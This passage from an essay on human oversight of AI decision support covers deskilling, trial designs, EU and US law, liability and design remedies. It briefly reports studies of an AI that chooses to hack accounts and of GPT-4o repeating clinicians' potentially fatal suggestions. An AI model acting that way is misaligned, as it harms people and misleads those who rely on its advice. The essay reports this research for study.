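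The same arithmetic works for a hospital audit that would miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time and a radiologist's second look that would miss it 60% of the time. If neither took place, most of the responsibility would belong to whoever should have run the audit. This seems right, and the method has the advantage that a reviewer's share shrinks if her training made her worse at noticing the error. But it requires knowing both failure rates and assuming that the two checks fail independently.

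### Agreement and deference

A reviewer who agrees with an AI may be deferring to it or may have reached the same answer herself. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the two by asking what she would have decided without seeing the recommendation. They call the decision "always aligned" if she would have agreed anyway and "yielding" if she agrees only when she sees the recommendation. She may also disagree either way, or disagree only because she has seen the recommendation.

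Nobody can observe the same decision made both with and without the AI's recommendation, but a trial can estimate how often the recommendation changes the decision. The trial hides the recommendation from reviewers in some cases, and the software has to record what it would have recommended in those cases. Suppose reviewers agree with the software 90% of the time when they can see its recommendation and 70% when they can't. If seeing a recommendation never makes a reviewer reject one they would otherwise have agreed with, the AI changed 20% of decisions. The entropy measure would give these reviewers the same score whether they agreed with hidden recommendations 70% or 90% of the time. In the Dane County bail experiment, the tool raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, so on the same assumption it changed only about 6% of the judge's decisions.

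The trial can also show whether people defer to the AI when they should. If the AI changes 20% of decisions and raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, the average gain per changed decision is 5 ÷ 0.20, or 25 points. In 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the AI would have changed 200, correcting 125 mistakes and causing 75.

Hiding the recommendation only removes influence through advice. A radiologist who learned from the same labels as the AI assistant would agree with it on faint shadows even if she couldn't see its score, and her agreement would look independent. To detect influence through training, a trial also has to vary what people were exposed to earlier.

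### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi therefore define four effects. *Y*(*a*, *b*) is the average result at a given time. Here *a* is 1 if people had the AI for all their earlier decisions in the trial and 0 if they had it for none, and *b* is 1 if they have it for the present decision and 0 if they don't.

- Global effect: *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), the difference between always and never having the AI.
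- Immediate effect: *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), the difference the AI makes to people using it for the first time.
- Habituation effect: *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 1), the difference earlier use makes to people who have the AI now.
- Skilling effect: *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0), the difference earlier use makes to people who have just lost it.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The immediate effect is influence through advice, on people the AI has not yet changed. Habituation and skilling are both influence through training, measured with the AI switched on and off. In an invented trial, radiologists read this share of scans correctly:

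| | No AI for this scan | AI for this scan |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI before | 80% | 86% |
| Always had AI before | 75% | 84% |

The global effect is 4 points, made up of an immediate gain of 6 and a habituation loss of 2. The skilling effect is −5 points, which is deskilling. If a trial reported only the global effect, readers would see a modest success and miss the habituation loss and the deskilling. A hospital would make a larger error if it estimated the software's value by switching it off for a day. Accuracy would drop from 84% to 75%, so the software would seem to add 9 points, but 5 of those are skill that the radiologists lost by using it.

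All three effects can also be positive. The Chinese experiment on lung nodules varied whether novices had AI in the workshop and in the test. The same subtractions there give an immediate gain of 7.7 points, a habituation gain of 5.8 and a skilling gain of 3.2.

If a system does harm at first and helps later, people may need practice on old cases before they use it on patients. If an early benefit fades, people may have come to trust the system too much or started to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

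### Giving and removing the AI at different times

Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects with a trial that randomly assigns people to different schedules of AI access. Some people always have the AI, some never do, some gain it partway through, and some lose it partway through. The gains and losses happen at different times for different people, which makes ten schedules over five periods.

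In each period, the researchers measure the AI's immediate effect by comparing people who have just gained it with those who haven't had it yet. They measure habituation by comparing long-term users with new ones, and skilling by comparing people who have just lost the AI with those who never had it. Both groups in each comparison are working at the same time, so a change in the patients or a general gain in experience affects both. The before-and-after colonoscopy studies had no such concurrent comparison to protect against these changes.

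A common alternative is to switch the AI on and off at random from case to case. People then form only part of the habit they would form with constant use, and they carry it into the cases without AI. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, half the cases have it, and constant use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long trial of this kind would understate the global effect by 8 points. The Dane County experiment used this design, and a test for carry-over found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

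The staggered design needs many more people. In one set of simulations with that 20-point habit, it estimated the global effect more accurately than the case-by-case design only when there were at least about 175 decision-makers. With a 10-point habit, it needed about 833. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89. A smaller staggered trial might still be worthwhile, because the case-by-case design cannot measure the other three effects without extra assumptions.

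The review covered 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published since 2023. Only 51 of them, or 19%, examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the AI was removed, although every trial exposed someone to the AI more than once. An AI tool did the searching and the first round of data extraction, and Wang corrected its answer to this question for 36 trials. The exact figure is therefore a little uncertain, but only a large error would change the conclusion that most trials don't account for people learning over time.

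### What the numbers can settle

Before a hospital buys a system, these measures can help it work out whether a human check is likely to add anything. Afterwards they can show whether the check is weakening. They are much less useful for deciding what someone owed a patient.

A small causal share doesn't remove a duty. A radiologist who approved every report without opening the X-ray would have a share of zero on the entropy measure. If her duty shrank with her share, she could escape it by neglecting it. Douer and Meyer rightly worry about the opposite injustice, blaming people for outcomes they could hardly affect. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to know how much she could have contributed as well as how much she did. The predicted share helps somewhat. If a careful radiologist would have had a share of 40% and she had 5%, she probably relied on the machine too much. If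 a careful radiologist would also have had 5%, the hospital gave her a job that nobody could do well.

The entropy measure also depends on people behaving consistently over time. If a reviewer follows the AI in 80% of cases in her first year and in all of them in her second, her share is 0.72 in the first year and 0 in the second. Pooling the two years would give 90% agreement and a share of 0.47, and someone might conclude that she was still acting as a check on the AI. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals until it settles. In their own experiments, they gave each student 50 practice trials per system and assessed the next 50, so that learning would not disturb the results. That suited their purpose, but influence through training is a form of learning, and the share may settle after the reviewer has already absorbed the AI's errors.

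Wang and Baiocchi's design allows for learning only from the start of the trial. If every radiologist in it had trained on the same platform, the group that "never had AI" would already share the platform's mistakes. The assistant might then seem to have little effect on how radiologists read faint shadows, because its advice would match what they already thought. A fair comparison would need people who had learned from other material, who may become hard to find. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the AI stays the same during the trial and that colleagues don't influence one another. The first assumption fails for many language models, and the second probably fails in most hospital departments.

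Trials measure average effects, which a tribunal would have to apply to a single X-ray. Suppose a trial found that radiologists with neither AI-shaped training nor AI advice catch 70% of tumours behind the collarbone, and those with both catch 30%. If the training and advice never helped anyone catch such a tumour, about 40 of every 70 misses in the second group would not have happened without them. For a typical patient whose tumour was missed by a radiologist with both, the chance that they made the difference would therefore be about 57%. That might persuade a tribunal that the training and advice mattered, but it wouldn't show how to divide responsibility between the data supplier, the developer and the hospital.

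## Who must answer in law, and who gets the blame

Even if nobody can measure how much each party contributed to a missed cancer, a court has to decide who broke a duty and who should pay. European law has detailed rules about AI advice and some about feedback loops and manipulation, but hardly any about software that teaches professionals. American law relies more on the clinician's ability to check the advice for herself.

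### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems. These include tools for credit scoring, policing and the courts, as well as most medical software that reads scans. The company that puts a system on the market is its "provider", and the organisation that uses it is its "deployer". In the case of the missed cancer, the developer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

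Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

This is an odd duty to give a provider, because it concerns another person's thinking. A provider might claim to have met it by displaying a warning, but warnings helped only somewhat in Vicente and Matute's experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives its radiologists a minute per scan creates much of the risk.

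Deployers have their own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

The radiologist's qualifications would probably have satisfied the first of these duties, because the article does not require a hospital to check whether the overseer learned from the same labels as the system. The minimum period for keeping logs is also too short for her case. The tumour was found eleven months after she signed the report, and a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the log by then. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so a court might well expect a hospital to keep cancer records longer.

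Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices are classed as high-risk under a different provision, so this article would not have entitled the patient to be told about the assistant.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old reading assistant for years without these protections.

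### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law already applies, and it can treat advice as a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

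The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the company that could explain it would not count as having made a decision. This kind of scoring is lawful only under one of the GDPR's exceptions, such as explicit consent, and usually only if people can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

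The ruling helps counter the defence that a person always signs off on the decision. If an insurer set its staff a target like the one reported for nH Predict, that would be strong evidence that they relied on the tool. It is less clear whether the ruling would cover a cancer score, because the case concerned loans.

The test works badly when AI influences a decision through training. If the radiologist would have passed the faint shadow even without the score, the developer could truthfully argue that she did not draw strongly on the score. Yet the patient was no better protected than if she had copied it.

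### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of a feedback loop in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that this rule expressly covers only systems that keep learning. It would seem not to cover a developer that freezes its reading assistant, collects a year of signed reports and trains a new version on them, although this creates the same feedback loop.

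Article 10, on data, fills part of this gap. It requires providers to examine their data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence future inputs. The developer of the new assistant would therefore need to consider whether the old one had shaped the radiologists' reports. But even if the developer corrected every label in its archive, the radiologists might still read scans as the old version taught them, and neither article requires anyone to check for that.

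### Manipulation and tampering

The Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban covers only systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived, such as a patient whose doctor the system misled.

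The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, because an effect is enough. The ban is still hard to use against a commercial sponsor. An assistant with secret instructions to favour one drug would probably count as deceptive, but if the drug was about as good as its rivals, a regulator would struggle to show significant harm. Practice Fusion's alert might have fallen outside the ban altogether, because the Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

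The ban does not cover honest mistakes either. The mislabelled scans distorted the radiologist's judgment, but nobody used a manipulative technique on her. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures against outside attackers who poison data or alter inputs. That requirement would apply to a teaching platform only if the platform is high-risk.

### Software that trains professionals

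The AI Act classifies some educational software as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define education broadly enough to include vocational and adult training, so an accredited programme for radiologists probably qualifies. Software that grades learners is high-risk if its grades count towards a final result, but software that tutors them, gives them feedback or adjusts the difficulty of the material is not.

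So the platform in the invented case would be high-risk if its marks helped determine whether the trainee qualified, and probably not if they were only feedback. Either way, she would have learned from the deducted points to ignore faint shadows.

A trainee doctor is usually also an employee, so another high-risk category may apply, which covers AI that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour. A platform might therefore qualify if it reported her marks to the hospital's managers or chose her real worklist based on her performance, but probably not if it were used only for practice.

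The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. A triage program that sends all abnormal X-rays to senior staff also changes what trainees learn, but providers don't sell it as educational software. It may be high-risk as a medical device, and its provider would then have to test how well it sorts X-rays, but not how it affects the training of those who see the rest. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a scenario generator built only for an army.

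The draft contains a rule against splitting up a system to avoid regulation. Connected systems that jointly influence an individual decision count as one. A lawyer could argue that this covers a teaching platform and a reading assistant from the same company. The argument would probably fail, because the platform influences the decision only through what a person learned years earlier, which is surely not the kind of connection the Commission had in mind.

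Even when training software is classed as high-risk, the education category exists mainly to protect learners. The European Commission describes the danger as harm to a student's education, career and livelihood. High-risk status would still help patients indirectly, since the developer would have to examine its data and test the software's accuracy. But the Act has no category for software that teaches people to make decisions about others, however many patients or defendants those decisions affect.

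### The American test of independent review

Under a 2016 US law, some clinical decision support software is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. To qualify for this exemption, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily on them.

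The FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they validated it. The FDA had expected such software to offer a list of options, but it now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

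The reading assistant would be a device in any case because it analyses X-rays. The test matters more for software that reads a patient's record and recommends a drug. Suppose a doctor learned to treat an infection on a platform built from the same flawed records as that software. She reads its explanation, compares it with what she knows and finds it convincing. She has reviewed the basis of the recommendation and has not relied primarily on the software, but the error from those records still reaches the patient.

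The test therefore does not work for errors that the doctor and the software share. It depends on whether the software provides enough information for a review, and it assumes that the reviewer's knowledge came from elsewhere. It can still work for other errors, and a good description of the data might warn a careful doctor that nobody had confirmed the diagnoses. But she would have to doubt the software's data while trusting her own training, which was identical.

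The two legal systems also treat human review differently. In the EU, human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the high-risk list, and the European Commission warns that a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to take part. In the US, a professional's ability to review the advice is one factor that can exclude software from device regulation. If that review is weaker than it looks, American patients may have no regulatory check to protect them. Neither system does much to regulate the teaching itself. The FDA, for example, does not generally treat educational tools for medical training as devices.

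### Claims for a defective product

The AI Act provides for fines, but an injured patient usually wants compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

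The directive would help the man with the missed tumour. If he made a plausible case, a court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology made it excessively difficult to prove that the assistant was defective or that it caused his injury, the court could presume the defect or the causal link, provided he showed that it was likely. The radiologist's own mistake wouldn't reduce what the developer owed him.

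A claim against the teaching platform would be much harder. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who had followed a newspaper's wrong advice about applying grated horseradish to the skin, holding that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer could argue that a mislabelled teaching scan is also just wrong information. The patient could reply that the platform is software that selects cases and awards marks, and that this function was defective. The patient's argument seems better, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

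Time limits are another obstacle. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but a radiologist may practise for 40 years.

The directive doesn't cover negligence by the radiologist or the hospital, which national law still governs. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

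### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. Public discussion focused on their mistakes. But automation had also left pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude, so part of what looked like personal incompetence came from how the industry used automation.

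This is closer to the radiologist's position than a case in which only the advice failed, because she had full control over the report but very little over how she had learned to read X-rays.

Elish bases her argument on a few well-known accidents, and operators do sometimes deserve the blame. Her examples show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but they don't show how often it does, and experiments are a better guide to that.

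### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing. Some read about a missed brain bleed and others about a missed lung cancer. The descriptions also differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

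| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist overrode it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overriding a correct AI hurt the radiologist's case, but agreeing with a wrong one did not clearly protect her compared with having no AI. When the radiologist had overridden the AI in the brain bleed case, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient, but this fell to 48.8% among those told how often the AI raised false alarms. That information made much less difference in the lung cancer case.

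The participants answered a short questionnaire individually, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. They also judged only cases where the radiologist was wrong, so the study can't show how they would treat someone who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful test. Still, a radiologist who knew these results would have good reason to follow up every alert.

The invented case belongs in the middle row, where over 60% would have found against the radiologist for the missed cancer. A defence lawyer could use the assistant's agreement with her as evidence that the tumour was hard to see. Jurors might treat that agreement as an independent second opinion if they didn't know that she and the assistant had learned from the same labels. The shared labels best explain the mistake, and telling jurors about them would weaken this defence but support another, that she had no way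 of knowing better.

An earlier experiment suggests that the content of the advice matters too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, but when it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar advantage.

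### How people divide blame between humans and AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied the more dramatic case of hacking bank accounts to make money. They varied whether a human or an AI gave the instruction and which of them did the hacking. British and American participants rated the human and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two scores don't have to add up to 100.

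| Scenario | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack, AI obeys | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks AI for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells human to hack, human obeys | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks human for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

The third scenario is the most like advice, because the AI proposes the action and a person carries it out. Participants blamed the person much more than the AI. They blamed the person just as much when the roles were reversed, which fits Elish's argument. But the person in this scenario knowingly committed a crime. A radiologist who believes a scan is normal would presumably get less blame, though the study did not include such a case.

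The second scenario counts against a simple version of the moral crumple zone. When the AI chose the harmful means, participants blamed it more than the person who had set it to work. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored safety test results or failed to run the tests. Participants gave the developer a causal rating of about 80 in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the human user but hardly changed those for the AI.

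So people are willing to look beyond the nearest human if someone tells them what the others did. These participants read a full account of everyone's conduct, which a patient or tribunal rarely has at the start. Blaming the AI itself does not help the victim, since the AI cannot pay compensation.

### Where liability should fall

The usual argument for holding the user liable is that she had the last chance to prevent the harm. The threat of a lawsuit gives her a reason to look carefully, and doctors already have insurance. The argument is convincing if she signs reports without opening the scans, but much weaker for errors she learned, because looking more carefully would not have revealed them.

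As AI teaching spreads, liability for users could also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the patient without a claim. If the radiologist were the only one who had learned from the platform, she would compare badly with the reasonable radiologist of negligence law. But if most of the profession had learned from it, her peers would also have failed to flag the shadow, and a court might find that she had met the standard of care. The patient could then lose his claim against her and, with it, his claim against the hospital as her employer.

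The hospital that deployed the software is a better candidate for liability. It chose the software, set the workload and could have compared old reports with later diagnoses, which no single radiologist could do. It can also pay compensation. The main objection is that a hospital can't inspect labels that a supplier keeps secret, and a small one may lack the staff to test what it buys. A hospital that feared liability for every error might also reject software that would save lives, as AI-supported breast screening may do. These are reasons to hold a hospital liable only for failing to make checks it could reasonably have made, but not to exempt it, because even a small hospital can easily ask how a supplier confirmed its labels.

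The case for holding the developer liable is that it knew, or could easily have found out, that nobody had checked the labels, and it could have corrected them once for all its customers. It can also include the cost of compensation in its price, and recover some of it from the data supplier if their contract allows. Developers object that they can't control how a hospital uses their products or whom it employs. This objection has some force for advice, because a hospital might use the assistant on patients it was never meant for. For teaching, the harder problem is proof, because the doctor will have learned from many other sources by the time a patient is injured. A developer could also face claims over lessons from decades ago.

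For the missed cancer, the fairest arrangement would let the patient claim full compensation from either the developer or the hospital, and leave them to divide the cost. The radiologist should pay only if she failed to do something a person with her training could have done. The patient would not have to work out who contributed what, but he would still need evidence that the platform had taught her the mistake. The law does little to ensure that anyone keeps that evidence. Article 26 covers only the logs of high-risk systems, and even those can be deleted long before a trainee treats her first patient alone.

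## Designs that protect judgement at the moment of decision

A court can compensate a patient only after the harm is done. To prevent it, designers can change what a decision-maker sees before deciding, or the order in which she sees it. Most of the designs in this table target AI's influence through advice.

| Design | What the person sees | What it targets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment before advice | The case alone, then the advice | Starting from the machine's answer | Time |
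| Forced reflection | A question or a delay before she can accept the advice | Accepting advice without thinking | Time and irritation |
| Explanation or confidence display | Reasons or a probability beside the advice | Trusting good and bad advice equally | Wrong advice may look more convincing |
| Selective advice or deferral | Advice on some cases only, or only the cases that software passes on | Bad advice where the system is weak | Accuracy tests for each type of case |
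| Evidence for and against | Findings that favour or oppose each option, without an answer | Agreeing by default | Time, and the loss of some good answers |
| Seeded errors | Known wrong outputs among real ones | A decline in checking that nobody notices | Extra cases, and possibly lost trust |

### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest design makes the person record her answer before the software shows its own. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this design on 150 people in Spain who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and its rating for the last case contradicted the witness statements.

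In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But once the first group had seen the rating too, only 43% of them still gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step. That difference could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When they could see the AI's ratings, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others were right about all three cases that the AI got wrong.

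Few people accepted the AI's wrong rating outright. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, while 67 settled on "medium", which also counted as wrong. The screen may have contributed to these errors, because asking people to confirm or modify the AI's rating made that rating the starting point again. Showing people their own answer and asking them to justify any change might protect their judgement better, but Agudo and colleagues did not test this.

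Judging first can also lead to worse decisions when the advice is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the model's opinion. The gap between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone did about as well as the physicians did with it, and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence about protection against bad advice.

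Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice is useful even if it doesn't improve their decisions, because it shows what the advice changed. In a study by Everett and colleagues, some physicians judged cases before seeing the model's opinion. In 36% of cases, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose after they saw it, and in 8% they fell. Without the first answers, nobody could have identified the cases that the advice made worse.

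The model also needs to answer independently. These physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case by itself first. In a sample of the transcripts, the list from that analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When GPT-4 was not given the physician's answers, the figure was 3%.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this problem in simulations with 21 configurations of eight models. After reading a misleading assessment from a simulated clinician, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o and practically zero for Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may be less easily misled. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions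 that experts had rated as potentially fatal. A doctor who receives such advice may mistake her own opinion, repeated by the model, for an independent one. A hospital can avoid this by having the model record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

### Making people stop and think

Researchers call designs that interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice "cognitive forcing functions". In an early experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer first.

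When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people immediately shown its suggestion found the right one 8% of the time. The figure was 27% with forced reflection and 49% with no AI. Forced reflection therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the meals, it made no noticeable difference to performance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital shouldn't choose between such designs by asking staff which they prefer.

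Results with language models are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

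The abstract reports that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. People who answered them accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than those who had no questions. After statistical adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people without questions. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment provides no good reason to adopt either set of questions. Participants nevertheless rated the two sets combined as the most helpful.

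Forced reflection can also fail in professional tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may most need prompting.

A likely reason for these mixed results is that a pause gives people time but no new information. It should help someone who already knows how to find the mistake. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would also take 50 minutes of a radiologist's day. If the same question appeared on every scan, she would probably learn to answer it without thinking.

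### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation can help a person check advice, but she may instead take it as a sign that the system is competent and not check. The effect seems to depend largely on how hard the advice is to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

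*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments that fit this account. People were asked to find the shortest path through a network or correct spelling and grammar, using suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Partial explanations, meant to make people think for themselves, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. People who can read a grammar rule can quickly check whether a correction follows it.

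Medical images are harder to check. In their experiment with systematically biased AI, Jabbour and colleagues also gave some clinicians visual explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that these did not stop the biased advice from lowering accuracy. A highlighted area shows which part of a scan affected the output, but a clinician still has to judge whether the software interpreted that part correctly.

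Explaining how the system works in general may not help either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people given such an explanation still did not learn to disregard poor recommendations.

Language models can also give wrong reasons for right answers. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes a model that often chose the correct diagnosis but misdescribed the medical image in its reasoning. A doctor who checked the reasoning might reject a correct diagnosis, or be persuaded by fluent reasoning to accept a wrong one.

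Confidence displays have the more modest purpose of showing people which answers to check more closely. They work only if the figures are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of answers given 90% confidence are right. Accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's recommendations improved physicians' scores in the trial of behavioural nudges, but in the experiment with meals, adding a confidence figure to the explanation did not clearly improve on the explanation alone.

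Calibration also depends on the labels used to measure it. If the data supplier's staff had marked nearly every faint shadow behind a collarbone as normal, the reading assistant could rate such shadows normal with high confidence, and it would appear well calibrated when tested against the same labels.

### Advice on some cases only

Software could also show advice only where it helps. Based on the gains and losses in accuracy from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, advice helps on average when it is right more than about 36% of the time. Suppose an assistant is right about 95% of ordinary X-rays and 30% of those with faint shadows. If the same gains and losses applied to X-rays, showing its advice would raise accuracy by about 23 percentage points on ordinary X-rays and lower it by 2.5 on those with faint shadows. The hospital should then hide the advice when a shadow is faint, even if the assistant's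 overall record is excellent.

To do this, the hospital would have to measure the assistant's accuracy on each type of case against independently confirmed diagnoses. It would also need a reliable way to recognise faint shadows before the score appeared.

Deferral goes further by letting software decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a person. Suppose the software reads 1,000 scans, 900 with 95% confidence and 100 with 60%, and its confidence is well calibrated. It will make about 45 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Passing on only the 100 uncertain scans would save a radiologist nine-tenths of her work and let her correct up to 40 of the 85 errors, but nobody would check the 900 scans that contain the other 45.

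People may welcome a narrower task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. Some also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. This is a good reason to select cases by rule instead of letting reviewers choose.

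Barot thinks deferral can avoid people's tendency to trust a machine too much or too little. But she warns that it relies on another automated system to allocate the cases, and does not satisfy the GDPR and the AI Act without further human involvement. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the good results are encouraging for sorting cases by rule, but not for letting software decide them alone. A radiologist who saw only uncertain scans might also lose her sense of what an ordinary scan looks like.

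### Evidence without an answer

A system can present evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. In the case of the missed cancer, it might have listed the shadow's density and the lack of a matching shadow on the other side as reasons to suspect a tumour, and an overlapping rib as a reason not to. With no suggested diagnosis to accept, the radiologist would have had to weigh the evidence herself.

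Everett and colleagues tested a similar design. Their system compared its diagnoses with the physician's, pointed out agreements and disagreements, and criticised both. Physicians who used it improved on their unaided scores, whereas Goh and colleagues had found almost no benefit from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. The difference between the two trials is suggestive, but they took place at different times, and physicians in the later trial had more experience with AI. Everett's physicians also saw the model's preferred diagnoses, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the system withheld them. In 10% of the cases where physicians answered first, the model failed to display the comparison.

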